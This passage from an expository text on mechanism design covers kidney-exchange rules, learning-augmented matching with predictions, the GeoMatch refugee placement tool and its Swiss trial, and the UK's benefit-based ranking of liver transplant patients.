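3. Among the matchings that remain, choose one with the most swaps. A fixed order of hospitals settles ties.

If North and South are on opposite sides, the rule matches 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 6 with 7, so North has three patients matched. If North hides pairs 5 and 6, the rule still matches 2 with 3, which leaves pairs 1 and 4 without a partner, and North has only two patients matched.

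The general proof compares the swaps made when a hospital is honest with those made when it hides. An honest hospital already gets as many internal swaps as possible, so hiding could help it only by adding swaps with other hospitals. Each extra swap sets off a chain of changes, since the new partner may give up an old partner, who then needs another. Outside swaps always cross from one side to the other, so a chain that starts at the hospital with a new outside swap can return to it only by removing an old one.

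Along any chain, the hospital can therefore gain at most two outside partners, one at each end. If it also loses an internal swap, two of its patients lose their transplants, so it is no better off. If it loses none, it could gain only if the rule had failed to pick a larger matching or had broken a tie wrongly. Without the two sides, a chain can pass through two other hospitals and return to the first with a second new swap. In one example with three hospitals and ten pairs, this lets a hospital gain two transplants by hiding two pairs.

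The guarantee of one half holds because the internal swaps gained make up for the outside swaps lost. Insisting on internal swaps rules out at most two outside swaps for each internal swap gained. The coin flips would have blocked each outside swap half the time anyway, so the loss is on average at most one outside swap per internal swap gained.

Ashlagi and colleagues also simulated the rule with realistic blood types and tissue incompatibilities. The last column of the table shows how often a particular hospital could gain by hiding its internal swaps from a programme that simply maximised the total.

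| Hospitals | Pairs at each | Most patients possible | Mix-and-Match | Every hospital matches internally first | Hospital gains by hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 39.7 | 38.8 | 37.3 | 56% |
| 4 | 50 | 91.1 | 79.3 | 83.5 | 73% |
| 10 | 30 | 146.1 | 124.9 | 133.6 | 72% |
| 30 | 15 | 229.2 | 197.7 | 212.1 | 46% |

Mix-and-Match does much better than its guarantee. But in every simulation with four or more hospitals, it matched fewer patients than if all the hospitals had first matched their patients internally, the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Ashlagi and colleagues reply that matching internally first is not an equilibrium, so hospitals would not necessarily keep doing so.

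They also tested a version that drops the two sides but still requires the most internal swaps. With four hospitals of 50 pairs each, it matched 96 per cent of the maximum when hospitals were honest. A hospital could gain by hiding its internal swaps in 13 per cent of cases, instead of 73 per cent. This version is not strategyproof, and the test covered only one way of hiding pairs, but a programme with many hospitals might reasonably prefer it because the coin flips lose so many transplants.

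### Consistency and robustness

Predictions offer another way to reduce such losses. The learned rules with exact proofs keep the trained part separate from anything a participant's own report could change. A rule that takes a prediction as advice keeps the prediction separate in the same way, and also limits how much a wrong prediction can worsen the outcome. Predictions of refugees' employment instead define what the placement is meant to maximise.

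Write $\mathrm{OPT}$ for the value of the best possible allocation and $V$ for the value of the one the rule chooses. The rule is $\alpha$-consistent if

$$\mathrm{OPT}\le \alpha V \quad\text{whenever the prediction is correct}$$

and $\beta$-robust if

$$\mathrm{OPT}\le \beta V \quad\text{for every prediction, however wrong.}$$

A factor of 1 is perfect, and a factor of 2 means that the rule may achieve only half of the best possible value. For minimisation problems, the ratio is inverted.

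### Deferred acceptance with a boost

*To Trust or Not to Trust* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2024) studies matching when the value of each pairing is public but compatibility is private. Suppose an agency assigns one courier to each delivery route. Everyone knows the fee each courier would earn on each route, but only the courier knows which routes she can drive. Each courier wants to maximize her own fee, while the agency wants to maximize the total.

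The agency also has a predicted assignment and picks a number $\gamma\ge 1$ that reflects how much it trusts the prediction. It then runs deferred acceptance, in which couriers apply to the routes they say they can drive, starting with the best-paid. For each route, the agency ranks applications from highest to lowest by the courier's fee, multiplied by $\gamma$ if the prediction gives her that route.

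Suppose Mara would earn 10 on the coast route and 9 on the hill route, while Nils can drive only the coast route and would earn 6. The prediction assigns Mara to the hill route and Nils to the coast route.

| Total fees | Mara can drive both routes | Mara can drive only the coast |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=1$, prediction ignored | 10 | 10 |
| $\gamma=4$ | 15 | 6 |
| Best possible | 15 | 10 |

With $\gamma=4$, Nils's application for the coast counts for 24 and beats Mara's, which counts for 10. This is the best result if Mara can take the hill route instead, but a poor one if she cannot.

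Neither courier can gain by lying, because the boosted fees depend only on public fees, the prediction and $\gamma$, so each route in effect has a fixed ranking of couriers. The usual proofs for the proposing side of deferred acceptance therefore cover both a courier who lies alone and a group who lie together.

The rule is $(1+1/\gamma)$-consistent and $(1+\gamma)$-robust. If the rule does not make a correctly predicted pairing, either the courier got a route that pays her at least as much, or someone else took the predicted route with an unboosted fee more than $\gamma$ times hers. Each pairing the rule makes can therefore block at most two predicted pairings, one with the same courier and at most the same value, and one with the same route and at most $1/\gamma$ times the value. Summing these bounds gives the consistency factor of $1+1/\gamma$.

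The robustness bound comes from comparing the rule's pairings with the best possible ones in the same way. The courier who took the route may now be the one with the boost, so her fee could be as low as $1/\gamma$ of the fee she displaced, which gives a robustness factor of $1+\gamma$. Setting $\gamma=1$ makes consistency and robustness both 2, while $\gamma=4$ gives a consistency of 1.25 and a robustness of 5.

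### Why no better trade-off exists

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved that no strategyproof rule without lotteries can improve on this trade-off. Their argument, with numbers for $\gamma=4$, uses these fees:

| | Coast | Hill |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| Nils | 0.99 | 1.02 |

The prediction gives Mara the coast and Nils the hill, for a total of 5.01, which is the maximum if both can drive both routes. In that case, a 1.25-consistent rule must achieve a total above 4, so it has to give each of them a route. Suppose it gives Nils the coast. If he says he can drive only the hill, the prediction is still correct, and the rule must give him the hill to keep the total above 4. He would gain by lying, so a strategyproof rule must give Nils the hill and Mara the coast even when he truthfully reports that he can drive both.

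Now suppose Mara really can drive only the hill. The rule cannot give it to her, because she could then get it by lying when she can drive both. The total is therefore at most 1.02, although 4.99 was possible. The ratio of the best possible total to the rule's total approaches 5 as the small differences between the fees shrink.

Choosing randomly between rules can lower the robustness factor on average without changing the consistency factor. If the fees are private, however, a prediction is of little use to a deterministic rule. With one route and two couriers, such a rule could limit the loss from a wrong prediction only by overruling it when the other courier's value was high enough, but that courier could then claim a high value falsely. To keep any consistency guarantee, the rule must always follow the prediction, so the loss has no limit when the prediction is wrong.

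### Predicted preferences or a recommended outcome

The agency's prediction is a whole assignment, not a list of the routes each courier can drive. In *Mechanism design augmented with output advice*, Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Vlachos (2024) argue for this kind of advice in general, because past records may show who won an auction but not what the losers would have paid, and because a recommended outcome can come from any program, even one nobody understands. They measure the advice's quality by how close the recommended outcome's value comes to the best possible under the participants' true preferences.

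The size of the errors in predicted preferences can be a misleading measure of a prediction's quality. Suppose ten jobs need machines, and the aim is to finish the last job as early as possible. Each job is predicted to take 1 hour on any of ten machines and 1.01 hours on an eleventh, but actually takes 0.99 hours on the eleventh. An earlier rule that uses the predicted times assigns all ten jobs to the eleventh machine, so they take 9.9 hours instead of 1. Yet the predictions were off by only about 2 per cent, and the allocation based on them, one job on each of the first ten machines, was still optimal.

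Christodoulou and colleagues' rule starts from that recommended allocation. For each job, it multiplies the reported time on every machine except the recommended one by a penalty, then gives the job to the machine with the lowest result. Payments give the owners an incentive to report their times truthfully. At full trust, the penalty is 11 here, so each job stays on its recommended machine. But with a bad recommendation, the rule's schedule can take up to $n^2$ times as long as the best schedule for $n$ machines, compared with $n$ times for the best strategyproof rule without advice. A rule with a full table of predicted times can achieve a constant consistency factor and a robustness factor of $2n$, so the extra information is useful when it is available.

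The housing mechanism uses top trading cycles. Each tenant starts as the owner of the flat recommended for her and trades it only for one she prefers. Nobody ends up worse off than under the recommendation, so if the recommended assignment is optimal, the final one is too.

In the worst case, almost all the possible welfare is lost. Suppose the first tenant likes flat 2 very slightly more than flat 1, and every other tenant cares almost only about the flat with her own number. The recommendation gives each tenant the next flat along, and the last tenant flat 1. The first tenant keeps flat 2, so the second cannot get it and keeps flat 3, and so on. With 100 tenants, total welfare is about 1 instead of 100. Rules without advice have equally bad worst cases, though, so the recommendation does little harm here even when it is wrong.

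In auctions, a designer can add the recommended allocation to the list of allocations an affine maximiser chooses from. The auction stays strategyproof and keeps its existing guarantee, and if the recommendation is perfect, it achieves maximum welfare.

### Plant-and-Steal

*Plant-and-Steal* (Cohen, Eden and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to two people dividing indivisible items without money, such as siblings with an inheritance. It measures fairness by the maximin share, the most a sibling could be sure of if she split the items into two piles and got the worse one. Without a prediction, no truthful rule for $m$ items can always give both siblings more than $1/\lfloor m/2\rfloor$ of this share, so with 20 items one sibling may get only a tenth of it. Letting one sibling pick a single item and giving the other the rest achieves this bound.

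Their rule uses a prediction of how each sibling ranks the items, which is easier to guess than exact values. Suppose the predicted rankings are car, piano, painting, watch, desk, clock for Rosa, and piano, car, watch, painting, clock, desk for Tom.

1. The rule lets the predicted siblings take turns. Rosa's pile is the car, painting and desk, and Tom's is the piano, watch and clock.
2. It "plants" the predicted favourite from each pile in the other pile. The car moves to Tom's pile and the piano to Rosa's.
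3. Each sibling "steals" the item she or he really likes best from the other's pile.

If the prediction is right, Rosa takes back the car and Tom the piano. If Rosa likes the watch best, she takes it and leaves Tom the car. The piles depend only on the prediction, and a sibling's report is used only to choose one item from a fixed pile, so lying cannot help.

Each sibling also gets at least one of her two true favourites. If either is in the other pile, she can steal it or something better, and if both are in her own pile, she loses at most one. The rule is 2-consistent and $\lceil m/2\rceil$-robust, so even with a useless prediction, its guarantee is almost as good as that of the best truthful rule that uses no prediction. When the prediction is partly wrong, the approximation factor grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of pairs of items that the prediction ranks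 in the wrong order.

If Tom takes two items at each turn in the first step, the consistency factor improves to 3/2, but the robustness factor rises to $\lfloor 2m/3\rfloor$. Cohen and colleagues proved that no prediction of any kind can bring the consistency factor below 6/5 while the robustness factor stays finite.

The cost of trusting a prediction differs a lot between these problems:

| Problem | Best factor without a prediction | Prediction correct | Prediction arbitrarily wrong |
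|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers and routes, $\gamma=4$ | 2 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Two siblings, $m$ items | $\lfloor m/2\rfloor$ | 2 | $\lceil m/2\rceil$ |
| $n$ tenants and flats | about $n$ | 1 | $n$ |
| $n$ machines, full trust | $n$ | 2 | $n^2$ |

The factors in different rows measure different things. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) says that every result must state separately what is predicted, the objective, the error measure and the kind of truthfulness it guarantees.

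### Results from 2026

Recent work examines which predictions help. *Knowing Who, Not How Much* (Goldner, Mohan and Tsilivis, 2026) studies buyers who arrive one at a time in random order, with the aim of leaving them as well off as possible after they pay. Predicting which buyer values the item most gives a truthful rule with constant consistency and robustness factors, but predicting how much buyers value it does not help, because the payments that keep buyers honest count against the objective. The impossibility results in *Online Fair Division with Frequency Predictions* (2026) also rely on missing information, since the predictions do not specify which of different people's predicted values belong to the same item.

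*Optimal Metric Distortion for Learning-Augmented Matching on the Line* (2026) uses a predicted matching to assign people to places along a line. The total distance is the minimum possible if the prediction is perfect and never more than three times the minimum. Lotteries may be an alternative to predictions for dividing items. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (2026) approximates each person's maximin share within a factor that does not grow with the number of items, but honest reporting is a person's best strategy only on average.

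### How much to trust the prediction

The agency has to choose $\gamma$ before it sees the couriers' reports. If it chose $\gamma$ afterwards, a courier's report could change how the routes rank her, and the proof of strategyproofness would fail. To choose well, the agency needs some idea of how accurate its predictions are.

Let $s$ be the total value of the predicted pairings that are actually possible, as a share of the best possible total. The rule's factor is at most $(1+1/\gamma)/s$ and never more than $1+\gamma$. With $\gamma=4$, it is at most 1.56 if $s$ is 80 per cent and 2.5 if $s$ is 50 per cent. The agency could have a factor of 2 without a prediction, so its guarantee improves only if $s$ is above 62.5 per cent. Past accuracy is a reasonable guide to $s$ until a new road or a new group of couriers makes the predictions worse. The robustness factor still holds then, but it guarantees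 only one-fifth of the best possible earnings, which is too little to reassure most agencies.

These factors describe the worst possible market, so a rule with a large factor can still usually perform well, as the kidney simulations show. An agency would also want to test several values of $\gamma$ on past assignments. The test would measure only average performance, but even a poor choice of $\gamma$ would not give couriers a reason to lie.

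The more serious weakness is that *To Trust or Not to Trust* defines strategyproofness with the prediction as a fixed input. Suppose the agency trains its predictions on the routes couriers have driven before. Mara gets the hill route, worth 9, because the prediction gives Nils the coast. If she turns down the hill for a few weeks, the system may classify her as unable to drive it and predict her for the coast, which is worth 10. She can then report honestly every week and still gain from those refusals.

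A prediction based only on other people's data would prevent this, but it would probably be less accurate. The problem is smaller when people take part only once, as most families do when they choose a school for a child. Hospitals in a kidney exchange take part repeatedly, so a programme that trained its predictions on their past reports could give them a new reason to hide patients.

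## Placing refugees by predicted employment

Switzerland distributes asylum seekers across its 26 cantons in proportion to population. Apart from a few legal exceptions, such as close family ties and health needs, officials do not consider where people want to live. Asylum seekers do not rank the cantons, so they have no ranking to misreport. The authorities can therefore make a learned prediction the goal of placement, rather than use it as advice on how to reach a separate goal. Since 2020 they have tested GeoMatch, a tool that recommends cantons based on predicted employment.

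### How GeoMatch picks a location

Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018), in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, described a method with three stages:

1. **Modelling.** For each location, a program fits a separate model to the records of refugees who went there in the past. The model relates their origin, language, age and other traits to whether they found work. The program then predicts every new arrival's chance of a job in every location.
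2. **Mapping.** Families move together, so the program combines the members' chances into one score per location.
3. **Matching.** A solver finds the placement with the highest average score, given the number of places in each location.

With a separate model for each location, the program can learn that a trait helps more in one place than in another. In the Swiss data, for instance, speaking French helped African refugees more in French-speaking cantons than in German-speaking ones.

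The second stage requires a value judgment about how to combine family members' chances of work. Suppose one partner in a couple has a 60 per cent chance of work in one town and the other has none, while each has a 30 per cent chance in another town. Their average chance is 30 per cent in both towns, but the chance that at least one of them finds a job is 60 per cent in the first and, if their chances are independent, 51 per cent in the second. The 2018 paper mainly used the chance of at least one job, while the Swiss authorities chose the average.

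For the third stage, take three families and three towns with one place each. These are the families' predicted chances of work:

| Family | Eastport | Milford | Lakeview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Berhe | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| Darwish | 50% | 40% | 40% |

Every family has its best chance of employment in Eastport. The solver assigns the Berhes there, because they would lose most by going elsewhere, and assigns the Amins to Milford and the Darwishes to Lakeview. The average chance is then 53.3 per cent, compared with 44.4 per cent if the office placed the families at random.

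### Gains on historical data

Bansak and colleagues tested the method on past arrivals. Their American data covered 33,782 working-age refugees whom one agency resettled between 2011 and 2016. They fitted the models to everyone who arrived before the third quarter of 2016, then reassigned the 919 refugees from that quarter who had no ties to a particular location. They did the same with 888 people who came to Switzerland in 2013. They assigned each location as many cases as it had actually received.

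| Country | Measure | Actual placement | GeoMatch | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | In work after 90 days | 34% | 48% | 41% |
| Switzerland | In work at the end of the third calendar year | 15% | 26% | 73% |

The GeoMatch figures are forecasts, since nobody can observe whether a refugee sent to Bern would have found work in Geneva. The models that made the forecasts also chose the placements, which tends to make the forecasts too high. Suppose a refugee has a 30 per cent chance of a job in either of two cantons, and each estimate is equally likely to be 5 points too high or too low. A program that picks the canton with the higher estimate will forecast 32.5 per cent on average. With 26 such cantons to choose from, it would almost always forecast 35 per cent.

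The forecasts also assume that past placements did not depend on anything missing from the data. If officers had sent the most motivated refugees to one town, the model would overestimate how much that town helps refugees find work. The assumption is reasonable here because Switzerland placed people at random and the American officers did not interview refugees before placing them.

A test on old records also cannot show whether officers would follow the recommendations, or whether similar refugees sent to one town would compete for the same jobs. In 2018 Bansak and colleagues called for a randomised trial.

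### Families who arrive one at a time

The historical tests placed a whole group of arrivals at once, but officers have to place each family before they know who will come next. If the Amins arrive first and take Eastport, where their chance of employment is highest, the best place left for the Berhes is Milford. Sending the Amins to Milford and the Berhes to Eastport would lower the Amins' chance by 10 percentage points and raise the Berhes' by 30.

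The Swiss version of GeoMatch assigns families using a rule from Bansak and Paulson (2020), *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing*. The program simulates the families likely to arrive later, then picks the location where the current family is least likely to take a place that a later one would need.

A rule based only on employment may send arrivals to a location unevenly over the year, so Bansak and Paulson designed a second rule that also balances the flow. On American data, it kept arrivals almost perfectly even with only a small loss in predicted employment. It also sends families to places the first rule would not have chosen, which gives the models more to learn from.

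### The Swiss trial

Between January 2020 and June 2023, the Swiss State Secretariat for Migration ran what appears to be the first randomised trial of such a tool. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, September 2026) reports the results for 2,000 cases, each a family or an individual. All had already received protection through a fast-track procedure, and the law did not tie them to a particular canton. About 54 per cent of the adults came from Afghanistan and 26 per cent from Turkey, and 84 per cent were men.

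For each case, a computer recommended either GeoMatch's choice of canton or a random one, with equal probability. Officers saw the recommended canton but not how the computer had chosen it, and they followed about 97 per cent of recommendations. The refugees did not know which group they were in either.

Each group had the same quotas for cantons and nationalities, so GeoMatch could raise employment only by changing who went where, not by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs. Its models used only gender, age, marital status, family size, nationality, native language and date of arrival, because the Swiss register does not record education or work experience.

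The main outcome was the share of months in work over the first three years, averaged over the adults in a case.

| Outcome | Random canton | Effect of GeoMatch | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of months in work | 22.3% | +2.2 points | 0.05 to 4.3 |
| Share of months in work, 2022–23 placements | 22.3% | +3.9 points | 1.1 to 6.7 |
| Any adult in work in month 36 | 47.7% | +5.2 points | 1.1 to 9.2 |
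| Any adult kept one job for six months | 40.2% | +5.6 points | 1.5 to 9.6 |
| Any adult ever worked | 60.9% | +2.3 points | −1.6 to 6.1 |

The main effect is about 0.8 extra months of work over three years. Its confidence interval barely excludes zero, and it includes zero when the researchers analyse individuals instead of cases. But they had registered this outcome before they received any employment data, and the other measures show effects in the same direction. GeoMatch seems to have helped people keep jobs more than it helped them find a first one.

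The trial found 4.6 more adults in work per hundred in month 36, below the 11 more people per hundred that the historical test forecast for the third year. The comparison is rough, because the trial had stricter nationality quotas than the test and GeoMatch could use only half of the places. Some of the difference may also come from the forecasts' built-in upward bias.

Even a small gain can be worth having if it costs little. Bansak and colleagues estimate that the average adult worked 0.7 months more, which was worth about 1,370 Swiss francs to the government in lower benefits and extra taxes. They put the running cost at 50 francs per adult, excluding development. A Swedish programme of language lessons, work practice and help with job search raised employment by 15 percentage points but cost about 2,400 francs per participant.

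*Policies for Refugee Integration* (Hainmueller, 2026), a review of 181 publications, lists better placement among the policies that the evidence on costs supports. Hainmueller is also an author of the trial. His review names effects on native-born residents and whether results carry over to other countries as major gaps in the research. Some of the jobs that refugees found in the trial might otherwise have gone to other people, and the separate quotas do not rule this out. According to *GeoMatch* (Global Compact on Refugees), an American resettlement agency has used the tool since 2023, but the Swiss trial does not show how much the tool helps there.

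### When the labour market changed

The trial began a few weeks before the pandemic reached Switzerland. GeoMatch had no detectable effect for people placed in 2020 and 2021. The tool still sent them to cantons it ranked highly, but within the top half of its ranking, a higher rank was no longer associated with more employment.

The models had learned from data on refugees who looked for jobs before the pandemic closed restaurants and hotels. The researchers retrained them about every three months, but each outcome took three years to observe, so the new data could not yet reflect the pandemic. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to fit a learned rule and the cases it is later applied to.

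The explanation is plausible, and the researchers had warned of the problem before seeing any results. But they had not planned to compare the periods, and the evidence for a difference is moderate (p = 0.04 with statistical adjustment and 0.07 without).

Deferred acceptance's guarantees do not depend on the labour market, so they held through the pandemic. GeoMatch has no such guarantees, and no robustness factor to limit the damage from wrong predictions. Useless predictions did no worse than the random placement they replaced in Switzerland, but they could do real harm in a country where officers place people by careful judgement.

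### What the rule leaves out

The Swiss authorities chose months of employment as the objective. A badly paid month counts as much as a well-paid one, and the register does not record wages anyway. Health, children's schooling and nearness to friends do not count.

The rule also maximises an average, so it can send a family somewhere other than its own best location, as it does with the Amins. Among people placed in 2022 and 2023, 34.4 per cent of cases with GeoMatch had nobody in work at any point in three years, compared with 39.0 per cent without it. The researchers found no sign that outcomes had become worse in any part of the distribution. But comparing two groups cannot show whether some families did worse than they would have in a randomly assigned canton.

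Above all, the rule does not take into account what refugees want. The government decides what counts as a good placement for a family, a judgment that school matching leaves to parents. Refugees who dislike their placement can rarely change it, because the law restricts moves between cantons. Within three years, only 5.4 per cent of cases in the control group had a member living outside their first canton.

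### Whether a false trait could pay

Refugees do not submit preferences to GeoMatch, but they do supply facts that its predictions depend on. Suppose the Amins want to live in Lakeview, where they have cousins. If a false claim raised their predicted chance of employment there from 30 to 55 per cent and left their other chances unchanged, sending them to Lakeview would give the best average. GeoMatch is therefore not strategyproof if people can misreport their traits.

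Such a lie would be hard to plan, because the family would have to know how the models respond to each trait and which places the program was holding back for later arrivals. Officials can check age and nationality against documents where these exist, but native language may be easier to fake. The trial does not settle whether families would lie, because the refugees did not know whether GeoMatch had chosen their canton. If the tool became routine, advisers or relatives might learn which answers lead to which cantons.

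### Choosing in turn above a floor

Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller (2019), in *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching*, proposed a rule that lets families choose without giving up the predictions. Their constrained priority mechanism is a serial dictatorship with a floor under the average predicted outcome:

1. The government sets a floor that at least one possible placement can meet, and puts the families in random order.
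2. When a family's turn comes, the program checks each location that has a free place. It asks whether, with this family there, it could still place everyone else so that the overall average reaches the floor. The locations that pass make up the family's menu.
3. The family gets the location on its menu that it ranks highest.
4. A family may rank only its favourite locations and declare itself indifferent between the rest. If none of its ranked locations is on the menu, it waits until the end, when the program places all waiting families to maximise predicted employment.

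Suppose the three families choose in alphabetical order and have these preferences:

| Family | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin | Lakeview | Eastport | Milford |
| Berhe | Lakeview | Milford | Eastport |
| Darwish | Milford | Eastport | Lakeview |

With a floor of 45 per cent, the three families' chances must add up to at least 135. If the Amins go to Lakeview, the program can still send the Berhes to Eastport and the Darwishes to Milford, for a total of 30 + 70 + 40 = 140, so the Amins get their first choice. Of the two towns left, the Berhes would prefer Milford, but the Darwishes would then go to Eastport and the total would fall to 120, below the floor. Eastport is therefore the only town on the Berhes' menu. They go there, and the Darwishes get Milford.

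| Floor | Amin | Berhe | Darwish | Average chance of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lakeview (1st choice) | Milford (2nd) | Eastport (2nd) | 40.0% |
| 45% | Lakeview (1st) | Eastport (3rd) | Milford (1st) | 46.7% |
| 50% | Milford (3rd) | Eastport (3rd) | Lakeview (3rd) | 53.3% |

With a floor of 50 per cent, only GeoMatch's placement passes, and every family gets its last choice.

No family can gain by submitting a false list, and the proof holds even if every prediction is wrong. The locations open to a family depend on the floor, the predictions and the places that earlier families took, but not on its own list, so it gets the best of them by submitting an honest one.

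The result is also Pareto-efficient among placements that meet the floor. If another such placement were better for some families and worse for none, the first family in the order to gain from it would have had the better location on its menu and chosen it.

The same floor can make other rules lose their strategyproofness. A version of top trading cycles could start from GeoMatch's placement and carry out trades until the next one would break the floor. In an example by Acharya and colleagues, one person wants to swap places with a second, but the swap would break the floor, so all trading stops. If the first person pretends to want a third person's place, a different swap goes ahead that meets the floor and leaves her better off.

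The guarantee for the constrained priority mechanism has two limits. The first is that families must be indifferent between the locations they leave unranked. Suppose the floor is 40 per cent, the form has room for only one choice, and the Amins have already taken Lakeview, the Berhes' first choice. If the Berhes name Lakeview, they wait and end up in Eastport, their last choice, but they would get Milford if they named it instead. A form with too few lines therefore gives them a reason to misreport.

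The proof's other limit is that it covers preferences but not traits. With a floor of 45 per cent, a false claim about their traits that raised the Berhes' predicted chance of employment in Milford from 40 per cent to 55 would add Milford to their menu.

### What the floor costs

Acharya and colleagues applied the mechanism to 561 refugee families who came to the United States in the third quarter of 2016. No agency had systematically asked refugees where they wanted to live, so the researchers inferred preferences from who had moved away in the past. They assumed that a family would rank a city higher if similar families were less likely to leave it. They kept each family's top ten cities and treated the rest as tied.

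| Placement | Average predicted employment | Families with one of their top three cities |
|---|---|---|
| Floor too low to have any effect | 41% | 25% |
| Highest possible floor | 52% | 15% |

The highest floor raises predicted employment by 11 points, but one family in ten loses a place in a top-three city. The first increases in the floor displace fewer families than the last ones, so a government could get part of the gain with relatively few families losing such a place. Even without an effective floor, only a quarter of families get a top-three city, because most families want the same few cities.

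The trade-off can be much worse in other settings. In a similar test with 1,000 kindergarten pupils in Tennessee, preferences were even more alike. The share assigned to a top-three school fell from 42 to 10 per cent, while the average predicted test score rose by only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

The order in which families choose also affects how many get their first choice. With a floor of 45 per cent, nobody does if the order is Berhe, Amin, Darwish, but two families do if it is Darwish, Amin, Berhe. The Darwishes' chance of work hardly varies between towns, so their choice has little effect on whether the floor can be met, while the Berhes' choice has a large effect. Acharya and colleagues found that putting families like the Darwishes first also helped in the refugee data. The mechanism stays strategyproof because this order does not depend on anyone's list, but the order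 could systematically put people from some backgrounds last.

In the American data, the cities that families seemed to prefer had little relation to where they were likely to find work, with an average correlation of 0.03. Acharya and colleagues suggest that refugees may lack information and would choose differently if they first saw their own predictions. That would reduce the conflict, since a floor overrides few preferences when people already want to go where they are likely to find jobs.

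But refugees may also have good reasons for their preferences. A family may accept a slower start at work to live near relatives, and employment after 90 days is a poor predictor of how the family will fare in ten years. The inferred preferences are also uncertain, since some people stay in a city only because they cannot afford to leave. An agency could learn more by asking families to rank cities, which the mechanism requires anyway.

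The height of the floor should depend on how reliable the predictions are. In Switzerland in 2020 and 2021, a high floor would have kept some families out of cantons they preferred, probably without any gain in employment.

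## Offering donor livers by predicted benefit

Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has ranked many adults who need a liver transplant by how much longer each is predicted to live with the offered liver than without a transplant. Patients do not rank livers, just as asylum seekers do not rank cantons under GeoMatch, and in both systems a learned prediction defines what the allocation should maximise.

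Before 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, offered each liver to a transplant centre according to where the donor died. The centre then chose among its own patients, mainly by how urgently they needed a transplant. Doctors measured urgency with UKELD, a score calculated from a few blood tests. A centre could therefore give a liver to one of its patients while a sicker patient waited in another city.

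A working group set up in 2013 looked for the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. In 2014 the group chose to rank patients by predicted benefit, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025).

### How the score ranks patients

The scheme uses two statistical models. The first estimates how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and the second how long she would survive after receiving this particular liver. The Transplant Benefit Score is the second estimate minus the first. Both estimates stop counting after five years. If $S_W(t)$ is the patient's predicted chance of being alive after $t$ years without a transplant, and $S_T(t)$ is her chance with one, the score is

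$$\text{TBS}=\int_0^{5}\big[S_T(t)-S_W(t)\big]\,dt$$

Over five years, or about 1,826 days, a patient who can expect to live 1,600 days with the liver and 300 without it scores 1,300.

The models use 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood results and the size of any tumour, and six about the donor. If no patient in a more urgent category takes the liver, the procedure is as follows:

1. The computer picks one of two lists at random. With 90 per cent probability it picks the main list, for people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. Otherwise it picks a list for people with other conditions, such as intractable itching, and ranks them by waiting time.
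2. On the main list, it keeps the patients who have a suitable blood group and weigh within 20 kg of the donor.
3. It calculates each patient's score for this liver and offers the liver to the patient with the highest. If her centre declines, the offer passes to the next patient.

The score applies only to livers from donors declared dead by brain-stem criteria. Livers from donors who died because their hearts stopped go to a nearby centre, which chooses the patient. In the scheme's first seven and a half years, offers to patients at the top of the main list led to about 2,400 of the roughly 6,600 transplants from deceased donors.

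### Deaths on the waiting list

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes how the designers chose the score. They fitted the two models to registry data, then simulated allocating livers to a separate group of patients, ranked by the first model alone, by the second alone and by the difference between the two. They judged the difference best on deaths and years of life. In the score's first two years of use, waiting-list deaths fell, patients survived longer from the day they joined the list, and survival after transplant did not get worse.

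The gains look smaller in later figures from NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025). The table counts patients who died or were removed from the list because their condition had deteriorated.

| Joined the list in | Transplant within a year | Died or removed within a year | Died or removed within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 14% |
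| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% | 12% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | not reported |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 9% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% | 9% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% | 11% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 12% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 13% (first six months) |

After the pandemic, the one-year rate stayed a little below its old level, but the two-year rate has almost recovered. This does not mean the score stopped working. The share of patients who get a transplant within a year has also fallen, and deaths might have risen under any rule.

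It is also hard to tell how much of the early gain came from the score, because the same reform replaced regional offers with national ones. That change would have helped very ill patients in badly served regions even if the NHS had kept UKELD. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues suspect that it explains part of the improvement (*Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*).

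### How younger patients lost priority

The new scheme gave more livers to older patients and fewer to younger ones, and death rates on the waiting list became similar across age groups. Younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60, according to NHS figures in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*.

In a study published in 2024, researchers modelled the score for 1,808 patients, using records from the transplant unit in Edinburgh. The two age groups they compared were equally ill according to UKELD and the scores used in continental Europe and the United States.

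| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer while still too well to qualify for the waiting list, but many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates highly urgent disease. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient charities quote this finding and jointly ask the NHS to review the weight given to age.

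Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 through other routes. The 133 transplants disprove Trivedi's claim, but they do not show that younger patients had a fair chance.

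### How a five-year horizon reverses an order

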